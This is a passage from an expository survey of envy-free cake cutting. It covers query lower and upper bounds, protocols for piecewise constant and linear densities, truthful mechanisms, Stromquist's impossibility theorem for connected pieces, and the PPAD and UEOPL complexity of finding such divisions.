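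Some comparisons have no slack at any prices. If Alice and Bob both value the first bundle at 0.60 and the second at 0.50, swapping doesn't change the total, so the price difference must be exactly 0.10 and both agents are indifferent. Linking each agent to every bundle she could hold in an assignment with the highest total gives a matching-covered graph, meaning that every link belongs to some complete assignment of bundles to agents. With suitable prices, only the linked pairs have no slack, and the agents in each connected part of the graph are still tied to one another.

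A group of k agents can have up to k² links, but 3k − 2 are enough to keep it connected and matching-covered. The mediator keeps k links for the current assignment, at most k − 1 for chains of exchanges from one chosen agent to all the others, and at most k − 1 for chains back. For ten agents, that is 28 links instead of 100. Ye et al. use a counting argument over sparse certificates like these to limit the number of queries.

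They add up the cost with a potential, a number that falls as the protocol makes progress and so limits how much work it can do. Theirs is based on the sum of the cubes of the group sizes. The algebra shows why cubes are the right choice. If a group of a + b agents splits into groups of a and b, the sum falls by

$$(a+b)^3-a^3-b^3=3ab(a+b).$$

Splitting a group into groups of a and b agents separates ab pairs and lowers the sum of the cubes of the group sizes by 3(a + b) per pair. That is enough to cover a number of queries per pair proportional to the size of the group being split. When ten agents split into two groups of five, the sum drops from 1,000 to 250, or by 30 for each of the 25 pairs. When one agent leaves the other nine, it drops to 730, again by 30 for each of the nine pairs. The total number of queries therefore stays within a constant times n³ however unevenly the groups split.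 With squares instead of cubes, the sum would fall by only 2 per pair.

The bound holds for all additive nonatomic valuations, including those that assign zero value to some intervals of the cake. It also holds no matter which point an agent names when a cut query has several correct answers.

### A hidden digit for each group

The lower bound shows that no deterministic protocol can improve on n³ by more than a constant factor. The adversary again uses almost uniform valuations, but now works with groups of agents, much as Procaccia had suggested. It assigns each group a secret digit in some base B and hides the digit in tiny transfers of value.

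A transfer moves a little of an agent's value from one stretch of cake to another. Her value for the whole cake is still 1, and her answers to the mediator's questions stay the same for any interval that contains both stretches or neither.

The mediator can't ignore the digit, however small the transfers are. A division that is envy-free for one value of the digit may leave somebody envious by a billionth of the cake for another, and exact envy-freeness rules out even that. The adversary can force the mediator to make on the order of n² queries to each group before he can read its digit. The number of groups is proportional to n, so the total is on the order of n³. The average agent therefore has to answer on the order of n² queries, whereas Procaccia's argument gives a lower bound of only about n/8.

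This difficulty remains even when the densities are smooth and as close to uniform as we like, whereas Woeginger and Sgall's lower bound for proportional division used clusters of tiny peaks. If every density stays within 1 percent of 1, the mediator can cut the cake into n equal lengths without asking any queries. Every agent then values every slice at between 0.99/n and 1.01/n, so nobody's envy exceeds 0.02/n, which is 0.2 percent of the cake for ten agents. All n³ queries are needed only to remove this remaining envy. The difficulty also remains if each agent can receive arbitrarily many intervals.

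### The growth rates in numbers

This table ignores constant factors and uses logarithms to base 2.

| Growth | Where it appears | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| n log n | Proportional division | 33 | 664 |
| n² | Procaccia's lower bound | 100 | 10,000 |
| n³ | Envy-free division | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| n⁶ log n | Aziz's protocol | 3.3 million | 6.6 × 10¹² |
| 2ⁿ | Exponential factor in Ye and Bai's bound | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

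With 100 agents and one question per second, n log n questions would take about 11 minutes, n³ eleven and a half days, and n⁶ log n 210,000 years. The exponential 2ⁿ exceeds n⁶ log n only from 33 agents onward.

Constant factors can matter more than growth rates. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi's randomised protocol takes O(n¹² log n) queries on average, and the constant in their explicit bound is more than 10¹¹⁵.

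### Randomised protocols and the number of cuts

The n³ lower bound applies only to deterministic protocols, whose questions the adversary can predict. If the mediator chooses questions at random, the adversary has to fix the valuations without knowing what the questions will be. Mackenzie and Suzuki note that earlier lower bounds for randomised protocols required connected pieces or allowed imprecise cuts. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi prove a lower bound on the order of n² queries on average for arbitrary pieces and exact cuts.

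The construction starts with agents who all value the cake uniformly, so an envy-free division must give each agent a total length of exactly 1/n. It then secretly changes the valuation of one agent, chosen at random. It raises her density by one half in a very narrow bump around a random point on the cake, and takes the same amount of value evenly from a wider stretch around that point. This stretch is slightly longer than 1/n, and the ends of the cake are joined into a circle so that it fits wherever the point falls.

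If both ends of an interval lie outside the stretch, the interval contains either all or none of it, so the agent's answer doesn't change. A query can therefore reveal the change only if the mediator asks the right agent, which has probability 1/n, and one of the interval's ends falls in the stretch, which has probability at most about 2/n. So each query reveals the change with probability at most about 2/n².

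If no query reveals it, the mediator outputs the same division as before, and the bump ends up in somebody's piece. Unless that piece belongs to the changed agent herself, she envies its owner. The owner's piece has length 1/n and can't cover the whole stretch, so what it loses in value there can't cancel the bump. The changed agent owns the bump herself with probability 1/n. A protocol that succeeds with probability at least p on every cake, and makes q queries on average when all valuations are uniform, must therefore satisfy

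$$p\ \le\ \frac1n+\frac{2q}{n^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\ \ge\ \frac{n(np-1)}{2}.$$

With 100 agents, a protocol that always succeeds needs at least 4,950 queries on average, and one that succeeds half the time needs at least 2,450. The same bound holds for chores, where the bump is a small stretch of lighter work and the changed agent envies the agent who receives that stretch for having less to do.

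This inequality gives no useful bound for very small p, because the changed agent may own the bump by luck. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi therefore change two agents in the same way. They can't both own the bump, so at least one of them is envious, and the bound becomes n²p/4 − 1.

Randomised protocols need at most O(n³) queries, because they can run the deterministic protocol. The true number lies between n² and n³, but we don't know where.

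The number of cuts needed is also unsettled. An envy-free division with only n − 1 cuts always exists, so the final division alone can't show that more are needed. Some stronger requirements do force more cuts. Procaccia cites a 2005 result by Busch, Krishnamoorthy and Magdon-Ismail that about n² cuts may be necessary if, for example, every agent must strictly prefer her own piece to all the others. Under that requirement, some valuations force the agents to take many separate intervals, while for others no such division exists.

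For ordinary envy-freeness, the O(n³) bound covers both cut and evaluation queries, so the protocol makes at most O(n³) cut queries and could make far fewer. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi's randomised protocol makes O(n¹¹ log n) cut queries on average, a factor of n fewer than its total, because most of its queries are evaluations at points it has already cut. The same ratio would give the deterministic protocol about n² cut queries. For proportional division, Arndt and colleagues showed that O(n) cut queries are enough, although every deterministic protocol needs about n log n queries in total. The n³ lower bound also counts cuts and evaluations together, so it doesn't rule out an envy-free protocol that makes O(n) cut queries and otherwise uses only evaluations.

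## When valuations are written out: piecewise uniform, constant and linear densities

All the query lower bounds rely on the mediator not knowing how the agents value the cake between the points he has asked about. If the agents instead write out their valuations in full, the densities are simple and pieces can be arbitrary, he can find an exactly envy-free division with little more than sorting and basic arithmetic.

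### Equal slices of every segment

Suppose all the densities are piecewise constant. The mediator merges the agents' breakpoints into one sorted list. Every agent's density is constant between neighbouring breakpoints, so value there is proportional to length. The mediator cuts each of these segments into n slices of equal length and gives each agent one slice of every segment. Every agent then values each agent's share at exactly 1/n of the cake.

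On the example cake, the merged breakpoints are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so the segments are the four quarters. Cutting each into four makes 16 slices and takes 15 cuts. If Alice gets the first slice of each quarter, she values her piece at 10 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 25 percent. Bob values the same piece at 2.5 + 10 + 10 + 2.5 = 25 percent, and Dan at 2.5 + 2.5 + 5 + 15 = 25 percent.

In general, s segments need ns − 1 cuts. If the mediator hands out the slices in reverse order in every second segment, the slices on the two sides of a breakpoint belong to the same agent, and s(n − 1) cuts are enough, or 12 in the example. If each of n agents has m breakpoints, there are at most nm + 1 segments, so the whole computation takes polynomial time.

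The price is fragmentation. With 100 agents and ten breakpoints each, there can be 1,001 segments and 100,100 slices. If the cake is a day of computer time, the average slice lasts less than a second. (If every agent must get a single interval, having the valuations in writing does not make the problem this easy.)

Equal slicing also wastes value. It gives each of the four agents 25 percent of the cake by their own valuation, the least that proportionality allows, because it ignores that Dan likes the last quarter far more than Alice does. Giving the agents the quarters from left to right takes three cuts and leaves them with 40, 40, 25 and 60 percent.

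### Sloping densities

Slices of equal length don't guarantee a fair division when a density slopes. If two agents both have density 2x, they value the left half of the cake at 1/4 and the right half at 3/4. *Truth, justice, and cake cutting* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2013) describes the remedy for piecewise linear densities. The mediator cuts each segment into 2n slices of equal length and pairs the first with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on. Each agent gets one pair from every segment.

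The two slices of a pair lie at the same distance d on either side of the segment's midpoint c. For a linear density f,

$$f(c-d)+f(c+d)=2f(c),$$

so the steeper end makes up exactly for the shallower one, and every pair is worth 1/n of the segment. With density 2x, the outer pair consists of the first and last quarters of the cake, worth 1/16 + 7/16 = 1/2, and the inner pair is the middle half, also worth 1/2.

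The innermost pair of slices forms a single interval, and the outermost slices of neighbouring segments can go to the same agent, so s segments take 2s(n − 1) cuts, twice as many as for step functions.

### The same densities reached by queries

Simple densities do not make the query problem easier, even for piecewise uniform valuations, the simplest class. Kurokawa and colleagues proved in 2013 that any protocol that finds envy-free divisions for all piecewise uniform valuations with fewer than f(n) queries also does so for all valuations.

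The proof replaces each agent's valuation with a piecewise uniform one that gives the same answers to the mediator's questions. Suppose the mediator has learnt only that Alice values the first quarter of the cake at 40 percent and the rest at 60 percent. A piecewise uniform valuation fits these answers if it has height 1.6 on the first quarter and from 0.625 to 1, and zero in between. In general, the height is the agent's highest average density on any interval between neighbouring points the mediator has asked about. In each interval, the new valuation has this height on just enough of the right-hand end to match the interval's value, and is zero on the rest.

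Filling from the right matters for cut queries because, by the proof's convention, an agent answers with the leftmost correct point. The counterfeit gives the same answer only if it assigns some value to the cake just before that point. The proof adds the final cuts to the list of points, so the real agent and the counterfeit also agree on the value of every piece. The protocol's division must be envy-free for the counterfeits, so it is also envy-free for the real agents.

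Lower bounds for general valuations carry over to piecewise uniform ones, so Ye's n³ lower bound for deterministic protocols holds even when every density takes only two values, zero and one common height.

The counterfeits can have about as many breakpoints as the agent has answered questions. Kurokawa and colleagues therefore limited the total number of breakpoints, k, and found a protocol for piecewise linear densities that takes $O(n^6 k\ln k)$ queries. It relies on a separating interval, which one agent (its champion) values at exactly 1/n of the cake and nobody values more highly. The champion gets this interval. The mediator cuts the cake on each side of it into 2(n − 1) equal lengths and pairs them from the outside in, which makes n − 1 pieces for the other agents.

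If all the breakpoints lie inside the separating interval, the densities are linear on both sides of it, and every agent considers the n − 1 outer pieces equal in value. The champion values each of them at 1/n, the same as her own interval. The others value each outer piece at 1/n or more and the champion's interval at 1/n or less, so nobody is envious.

The mediator doesn't know where the breakpoints are, but he can cover the cake with at most n² + 1 separating intervals and test the division each one gives. If every test fails, no single interval of the cover contains all the breakpoints. He then cuts the cake at the ends of these intervals, which separates at least two breakpoints, and treats each part as a new cake. On the example cake, the stretch from 1/4 to 3/4 is worth 40 percent to Alice, so no separating interval can contain all three breakpoints, and he has to go on to smaller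 parts unless a test succeeds anyway.

The query bounds of Aziz's and Ye's protocols don't depend on the number of breakpoints. This can matter even when the valuations are written out, because the mediator can answer the queries himself. Equal slicing needs more cuts with every breakpoint, but a protocol that makes O(n³) queries and cuts only at points that came up in a query makes O(n³) cuts, however many breakpoints the densities have.

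When the valuations are written down, the mediator needs no queries. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi's randomised lower bound on queries holds even when every density is a step function with heights between 1/2 and 3/2. In the simpler version of their construction, only one agent has breakpoints, and she has four. If 100 such agents write their densities down, the mediator slices five segments with 495 cuts in total, whereas a query protocol that always succeeds needs thousands of queries on average.

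A division is Pareto optimal if no other division gives some agent more without giving another less. Kurokawa and colleagues prove that no protocol with a finite number of queries guarantees such a division, even for piecewise constant densities. If Alice's piece contains an interval in which the mediator has asked her nothing, part of that interval may be worthless to her but not to Bob. When the densities are written out as step functions, the mediator can find a Pareto-optimal division by solving a linear program that maximises the agents' total value.

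### Allowing a little envy

For ε-envy-freeness with arbitrary pieces, there has long been an easy method that works for all additive valuations. Suppose that 1/ε is a whole number. Each agent marks the points that divide the cake into 1/ε parts worth ε each to her. All the marks together divide the cake into cells, and no cell is worth more than ε to anyone. Each agent then evaluates the cake up to every mark that the others made. This takes

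$$n^2\left(\frac1\varepsilon-1\right)$$

queries in total, and the mediator now knows what every cell is worth to every agent. In Procaccia's version, which *Contiguous Cake Cutting* outlines, the agents take turns to pick their favourite remaining cell until none are left.

Suppose that Alice picks first and Bob second. When Bob makes his first pick, Alice's second cell is still available, so he likes his first cell at least as much as her second. In the same way, he likes his second at least as much as her third, and so on. He can therefore envy Alice only because of her first cell, which is worth at most ε to him.

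Richard Lipton and three colleagues published another method, envy-cycle elimination, in 2004. The mediator hands out the cells one at a time, always to an agent whom nobody envies. Anyone who envies her afterwards does so by at most the value of that cell. If every agent is envied by someone, the mediator exchanges bundles along cycles of envy, as in Psomas's proof that a trim exists, until somebody is unenvied. This doesn't increase anyone's envy, because the bundles stay the same and nobody gets a worse one.

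For ten agents and ε = 0.01, a tenth of a fair share, either method takes 9,900 queries. If ε is no larger than a fair share of 1/n, the formula gives at least n²(n − 1) queries, while Ye's protocol removes all envy with O(n³). With arbitrary pieces, tolerating envy therefore no longer improves the growth rate, though the simple methods have a much smaller constant factor and are far easier to carry out.

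We can't save the evaluations by turning each agent's marks into a step function and slicing its segments equally. All of Alice's value might lie in the first slice of every segment, and whoever got those slices would then have everything she values. Brânzei and Nisan use such step functions for connected pieces, with O(n/ε) queries. A connected piece has only two ends, so the estimate of its value can be wrong in at most two of an agent's cells. However, their method has to search through exponentially many divisions.

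### Whether agents will write the truth

Agents may misreport their valuations to a mediator who relies on written ones. A mechanism is a rule that turns reported valuations into a division. It is truthful if no agent can get a piece she likes better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Equal slicing is not truthful, because the agents' reports determine where the segments lie. Suppose Alice wants only the left half of the cake, Bob values all of it equally, and Alice always gets the left slice of each segment. If she is honest, there is a breakpoint at 1/2, and she gets the first and third quarters, which is half of what she wants. If she claims to want the whole cake, there is no breakpoint, and she gets the entire left half. Equal division would be truthful if the segments were fixed in advance, since no report could then change it.

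Chen and colleagues fix this by assigning the pieces at random. The mediator cuts the cake into n pieces that all agents value equally according to their reports, then gives each agent a random piece. An honest agent values every piece at 1/n of the cake, so she is certain to get her fair share. A dishonest agent may change the pieces, but their average value to her is still 1/n of the cake. Lying therefore gains nothing on average, which makes the mechanism truthful in expectation, and the division is always envy-free if the reports are honest. The mechanism works for piecewise constant and piecewise linear densities. Bu, Song and Tao (2021), in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, object that agents may differ in their attitude to risk and that a source of randomness everyone trusts is hard to find.

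For piecewise uniform densities, Chen and colleagues found a deterministic truthful mechanism. Each agent reports which parts of the cake she wants. For every group of agents, the mediator computes the total length of cake that at least one member wants, divided by the size of the group. He starts with the group that has the smallest average and gives each member pieces she wants whose total length equals that average. He then repeats this with the remaining agents and cake, and throws away whatever nobody wants.

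Suppose that Alice and Bob share a backup server for a day. Alice can use it from hour 0 to hour 10 and Bob from hour 4 to hour 12. The average is 10 hours for Alice alone, 8 for Bob alone, and 12/2 = 6 for the two together. So each gets six usable hours: Alice from 0 to 6, and Bob from 6 to 12. The mediator discards the other 12 hours. Alice could try two kinds of lie:

- If she also claims hours 12 to 14, each agent gets seven hours. Alice's seven include the two useless ones, so she has five that she can use.
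- If she hides hours 0 to 2, the total shrinks to ten hours and each agent gets five. She gains one hour of the time that both want but loses two that were hers for the asking.

This depends on discarding the unwanted hours. If the mediator instead gave Alice the earlier half of all unclaimed time, she could leave hours 0 to 2 out of her report, get them anyway on top of the five, and have seven hours instead of six. *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* (Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong, 2018) presents a different mechanism for two agents with piecewise uniform valuations that is truthful and envy-free and allocates the whole cake.

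Chen and colleagues asked whether their result extends to piecewise constant densities. Haris Aziz and Chun Ye showed, in *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations* (2013), that it can't if the division must also be Pareto optimal, because every truthful mechanism is then a dictatorship. Bu and colleagues settled the original question by showing that no deterministic truthful mechanism is proportional, even for two agents who want every part of the cake and even if the mediator may throw cake away.

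Their proof assumes that a mechanism exists and applies it to six pairs of reports. Each entry in this table lists an agent's heights on the four quarters of the cake, and δ is a small number such as 0.01. The heights are not scaled to make the whole cake worth 1.

| Case | Agent 1's heights | Agent 2's heights | Agent 1 must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | first and second quarters |
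| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | δ, δ, 1, 1 | first and second quarters |
| 3 | ½, ½, 1, 1 | δ, δ, 1, 1 | first and third quarters |
| 4 | 1, δ, 2δ, δ | δ, δ, 1, 1 | first and third quarters |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − δ, δ, 1, 1 | first and second quarters |
| 6 | 1, δ, 2δ, δ | 1 − δ, δ, 1, 1 | impossible |

In case 1, each agent must get half of the length. The mechanism may give agent 1 any half, which is labelled the left one. In case 2, agent 2 could claim to be indifferent, as in case 1, and get the right half, so an honest report must bring him at least as much. He can't have more than half of the length, because agent 1 needs the other half. In case 3, agent 1 can't get more than half of the length either, or she would submit this report in case 2. Proportionality then requires the mechanism to split both halves of the cake equally, and the quarters are labelled accordingly. Cases 4 and 5 follow in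 the same way, because in each of them one agent could submit a report from an earlier case and get their best half of the cake.

In case 6, agent 1 could claim to be indifferent, which leads to case 5 and gives her the left half. That half is worth 0.2525 to her when δ = 0.01, so she must get nearly all of the first quarter or she would lie. Agent 2 can't get more than about half of the right half, or he would submit his case 6 report in case 4. He therefore needs about half of the first quarter to reach his fair share. If he gets it, agent 1's piece is worth at most 0.139 to her, so she would rather lie.

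A similar argument rules out truthful mechanisms that guarantee each agent 0.974031 of a fair share. Bu and colleagues left open whether smaller guarantees are possible. They also found an exception for piecewise constant densities that all rise from left to right, or all fall, as with advertising slots that lose value further down a web page. If the densities rise, the agents go one after another. The first divides the cake at her own breakpoints and takes the leftmost 1/n of each segment, the second divides the rest at his and takes the leftmost 1/(n − 1), and so on. An agent can't gain by hiding a breakpoint, because the leftmost part of an interval never has a larger share of the interval's value than of its length.

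Truthfulness is harder to guarantee when a protocol uses queries, because an agent can adapt her lies to the questions. Kurokawa and colleagues prove that no truthful, envy-free protocol uses a number of queries bounded in terms of the number of agents and breakpoints, even for piecewise constant densities. According to Bu and colleagues, Simina Brânzei and Peter Bro Miltersen proved that under any truthful protocol some agent gets nothing of value. With two agents, essentially the only truthful protocol gives the whole cake to one of them.

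Bu and colleagues therefore propose a weaker standard, under which any lie that might help an agent must also risk leaving her with less than 1/n. Cut-and-choose meets it, because if Alice cuts just to the left of 1/2 to exploit Bob's tastes and has misjudged them, she gets less than half of the cake. Neither Dubins and Spanier's moving-knife procedure nor Even and Paz's method meets it, but Bu and colleagues construct two mechanisms that do. One is envy-free, and the other is proportional and gives every agent a connected piece.

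## Connected envy-free pieces: they exist, but no finite protocol finds them

Envy-free protocols that allow arbitrary pieces can leave an agent with hundreds of slivers, which are of little use when the cake is farmland or a block of machine time. Walter Stromquist objected in 1980 that someone who hopes for a modest interval may get "a countable union of crumbs", a remark quoted in *Contiguous Cake Cutting*.

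Requiring connected pieces doesn't make proportional division harder, because Even and Paz's method already gives each agent a single interval. A connected envy-free division also always exists, but with three or more agents, no finite protocol is guaranteed to find one.

### Why a connected envy-free division always exists

Stromquist and Douglas Woodall independently proved this in 1980. Forest Simmons found another proof, which Su (1999), in *Rental Harmony*, made widely known. For three agents it goes as follows:

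1. Two cuts divide the cake into pieces of lengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, which add up to 1. The possible triples of lengths form a triangle. At each corner, one piece is the whole cake. Along each side, one of the pieces is empty.
2. Divide the triangle into many small triangles and give each vertex an owner, so that Alice, Bob and Carol each own one vertex of every small triangle.
3. Each vertex stands for a pair of cuts. Ask its owner which piece she would choose if the cake were cut there, and label the vertex 1, 2 or 3 accordingly.
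4. Find a small triangle with all three labels.
5. Repeat this with finer and finer triangles and take a limit.

Step 4 uses a lemma that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928. If the three corners have different labels, and no vertex on a side has the label of the opposite corner, then an odd number of small triangles have all three labels, so at least one does. The labels in step 3 meet these conditions because an agent's favourite piece is worth at least a third of the cake to her, so she never chooses an empty one. Each corner therefore gets the number of the piece that is the whole cake, and no vertex on a side gets the number of the piece that is empty there.

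Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol share the example cake without Dan, and that the mediator divides each side of the triangle into four. One small triangle has these vertices:

| Owner | Lengths of the pieces | Owner's values, in percent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 60, 20, 20 | 1 |
| Bob | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 10, 80, 10 | 2 |
| Carol | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 25, 25, 50 | 3 |

The three agents want different pieces, but each is choosing from a different division. If the mediator uses Bob's division, Carol gets the last quarter and envies Bob by 25 points. In a finer grid, the three divisions are nearly the same, so the envy in any one of them is nearly zero.

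There are only six ways to match the agents with the labels, so one of them occurs in infinitely many of the shrinking triangles. Some infinite sequence of these triangles closes in on a single point. Values change continuously as the cuts move, so at this point each agent likes her own piece at least as much as the others. In the example, one exactly envy-free division has cuts at 0.3 and 0.65. Alice values her piece at 44 percent of the cake, Bob values his at 56 percent and Carol values hers at 35 percent.

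With n agents, the triangle becomes an (n − 1)-dimensional simplex, and the only new difficulty is assigning the owners. The proof does not require adding the values of pieces, so it also works for valuations that are not additive. An agent's choice may even depend on how the rest of the cake is cut.

### Stromquist's impossibility theorem

Step 5 involves infinitely many triangles. Stromquist (2008), in *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols*, proved that no finite protocol can find the same kind of division. In each step of his model, a mediator chooses an agent and a value α, and she marks the point where the cake to the left is worth α to her. In the same step, all the agents tell him what the cake to the left of the mark is worth to them. At the end he must cut at two of the marks. The result holds even if he chooses his questions at random and the number of steps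 is unbounded, as long as the protocol always stops.

The proof uses a family of valuations for which only one pair of cuts works. Here is one member, with cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 and values in percent:

| | Left piece | Middle piece | Right piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| Agent B | 28 | 36 | 36 |
| Agent C | 36 | 28 | 36 |

Each agent has two favourite pieces, so the mediator can give the pieces from left to right to A, B and C, or to C, A and B. Suppose that each agent's value is spread evenly within each third. Any other cuts fail:

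- If the middle piece grows at one or both ends and shrinks at neither, A and B both insist on it.
- If it shrinks at one or both ends and grows at neither, nobody will take it.
- If both cuts move to the right, A and C prefer the left piece to the right one, so B has to take the right one. The strip that the right piece loses goes to the middle piece, so it counts twice in B's comparison. B therefore accepts the right piece only if the left cut has moved at least twice as far as the right cut. But then A and C both want the left piece, and nobody takes the middle one. The same reasoning, with the roles exchanged, applies when both cuts move to the left.

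Stromquist's general family replaces 36 percent with a number t and 28 percent with 1 − 2t, and lets the cuts lie elsewhere. He keeps all densities between about 0.71 and 1.41, which is enough for the argument about the third case to work for every member of the family.

The mediator therefore has to mark exactly the right two points, and an adversary can always prevent this. If the mediator asks agent A for her 36 percent point, which is 1/3, the adversary leaves A's valuation unchanged but raises t to 36.1 percent. The cuts must now be at A's 36.1 and 72.2 percent points, about 0.334 and 0.669. To fit the new table, the adversary adjusts the valuations of B and C, but only close to the old cuts, where there are no earlier marks. (If a mark lies nearby, a smaller change in t will do.) All earlier answers remain correct, but the new mark at 1/3 is no longer at a required cut.

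The adversary may have to do this infinitely often, so he makes the affected stretches shrink towards nothing. The valuations then converge to a member of the family for which the mediator never marks either cut. Stromquist compares the mediator's task to guessing an arbitrary real number when the only replies are "too high" and "too low". Asking everyone about every fraction α in turn doesn't help either, because t may be irrational. For more than three agents, the table has a ring of pieces in which each agent has two neighbouring favourites, and the proof is the same.

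The theorem concerns exact divisions. If both cuts are within 0.001 of the right places, nobody's envy exceeds half a percent of the cake. A finite protocol can reach any such precision, though the number of queries it needs depends heavily on the number of agents. The theorem also requires allocating the whole cake. Ye and Bai note that if some cake may be left over, bounded protocols can give every agent a connected piece of positive value without envy.

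The impossibility result does not cover moving-knife procedures either. In Stromquist's 1980 procedure, a referee moves a sword from left to right over the cake, while each of three agents holds a knife over the point that she thinks halves the value of the cake to the right of the sword. When an agent values the piece to the left of the sword as much as the better of the other two pieces, she calls out, and the referee cuts at the sword and at the middle knife. The caller gets the left piece. Of the other two agents, the one whose knife is nearer the sword gets the middle piece, and the other gets the right piece. The division is connected and envy-free, but the agents have to adjust their knives continuously, which no finite list of queries can reproduce exactly.

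Nor does the theorem apply to a mediator who has the valuations in writing and needs no queries.

### Why NP-hardness is the wrong measure

Finding a connected envy-free division is a search problem that always has a solution. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class TFNP in 1991 for problems of this kind whose solutions are quick to check.

A problem in TFNP is very unlikely to be NP-hard. Suppose a fast method could turn any jigsaw puzzle into a cake, and any fair division of that cake into a solution to the puzzle if one exists. The cake made from an unsolvable puzzle would also have a fair division. That division would be a short proof that the puzzle is unsolvable, because anyone could check that it is fair and does not lead to a solution. Most researchers doubt that all unsolvable puzzles have such short proofs.

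Papadimitriou therefore grouped the problems in TFNP by the reason why a solution must exist. For cake cutting, that reason is Sperner's lemma.

### Sperner's lemma as a walk, and PPAD

Su proves the lemma by treating the large triangle as a house and the small triangles as its rooms. A door is an edge with a 1 at one end and a 2 at the other. A room with labels 1, 2 and 3 has exactly one door, and every other room has two doors or none. The only outer wall with doors runs from the corner labelled 1 to the corner labelled 2.

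The walk starts at the corner labelled 1 and follows this wall to the first door. It goes in and leaves each room by its other door. It can't enter a room twice, because that room would need a third door. So it either ends in a room with all three labels or comes back out through the wall. If it comes out, it continues along the wall from the door's endpoint labelled 1, past any other vertices labelled 1, to the next door, and goes in again. There are finitely many rooms, so the walk must end in one with all three labels.

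If you keep the 1 on the same side each time you pass through a door, every room on the walk has a fixed next room and a fixed previous one. A house with a million steps along each wall has a trillion rooms, and the walk may visit a large share of them. The mediator can work out the doors of any room from the valuations with a little arithmetic, without a plan of the whole house.

The End-of-Line problem is this situation without the geometry. Its input consists of two Boolean circuits, a successor S and a predecessor P, which each map n-bit strings to n-bit strings. There is an arrow from x to y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x, so each string has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The all-zeros string has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find another string with an arrow on only one side. One must exist because the line starting at the all-zeros string has to end, though a solution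 may also be the start or end of another line. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ strings, far too many to follow one by one.

PPAD is the class of TFNP problems that can be translated into End-of-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-Line can be translated into it in the same way, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. In 2012, Xiaotie Deng, Qi Qi and Amin Saberi turned Simmons's proof into a polynomial-time translation into End-of-Line, so finding a connected ε-envy-free division is in PPAD, even when ε is written in binary.

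A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would give one for every problem in PPAD. One of these is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several proofs that PPAD is hard if certain cryptographic problems are, such as solving linear equations with small random errors added. Still, PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence than NP-hardness that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. If P equalled NP, every problem in PPAD would have one, but that could also be true if P and NP differ.

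### UEOPL: one path that always climbs

In *Unique End of Potential Line* (2018), Fearnley, Gordon and colleagues defined a smaller class, UEOPL, by adding two requirements to End-of-Line. A third circuit gives every string a number, its potential, which must rise along every arrow. The line that starts at the all-zeros string must also be the only one.

Nobody can check these requirements in advance, so a proof that the input violates them also counts as a solution. The proof can be an arrow along which the potential does not rise, the start of a second line, or two strings that cannot be on the same line. For example, if a string has potential 7 and its successor has potential 10, then a string with potential 8 must be on another line, because everything earlier on the first line is below 7 and everything later is above 10.

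These requirements do not provide a shortcut, although they seem to make the problem easier. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) explain in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* that it is easy to compute the potential of a given string but not to find a string with a given potential, so binary search along the line is impossible.

UEOPL is contained in PPAD, so UEOPL-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness. A polynomial-time algorithm for a UEOPL-hard problem would, among other things, solve these two:

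- The P-matrix linear complementarity problem gives a matrix M, of a type that guarantees a single solution, and a vector q. It asks for vectors w and z without negative entries such that w = Mz + q and, in every position, w or z is zero. Researchers have looked for a polynomial-time algorithm since at least 1978, and *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (2026) still calls its complexity "a notorious open problem".
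- In a simple stochastic game, two players move a token around a network in which chance decides some of the moves. This evidence has become weaker. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) solves a related type of game in polynomial time when the number of chance positions is fixed, and cites a quasipolynomial algorithm, far faster than an exponential one, for any number of them.

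Mackenzie and Suzuki add that UEOPL is hard under strong assumptions about program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but reveals nothing else.

### Exact divisions in PPAD

A solution to a problem in PPAD must be a finite string, but the cuts in an exact envy-free division can't always be written as fractions. If two agents both have density 2x, the only envy-free cut is at 1/√2, which is irrational. A cut query finds this point exactly, but a computer that works with fractions can only approximate it. Exact division therefore belongs to a larger class, FIXP, whose problems ask for a fixed point of a function that may multiply and divide its variables. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) proves that connected envy-free division is FIXP-complete for very general valuations.

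Piecewise constant densities avoid this difficulty, because some envy-free division then has rational cuts. *Contiguous Cake Cutting* shows that such a division can be found by computing an ε-envy-free division for a very small ε and rounding it. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) obtains an exact division without this rounding step. Its construction starts with any n lengths that add up to 1. Each agent spreads one unit of demand over her favourite pieces, and each piece can receive at most one unit in total. All the length then goes to the pieces with the most unused capacity.

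This adjustment has a fixed point, where the lengths no longer change. Suppose some agent's demand is partly refused there. Then one of her favourite pieces is full, and it has positive length because she never prefers an empty piece. But at a fixed point only the pieces with the most room left have positive length, so no piece has any room. The n pieces have then accepted all n units and refused nothing, which contradicts the assumption. So all the demand is accepted, and Hall's marriage theorem shows that every agent can have one of her favourite pieces to herself.

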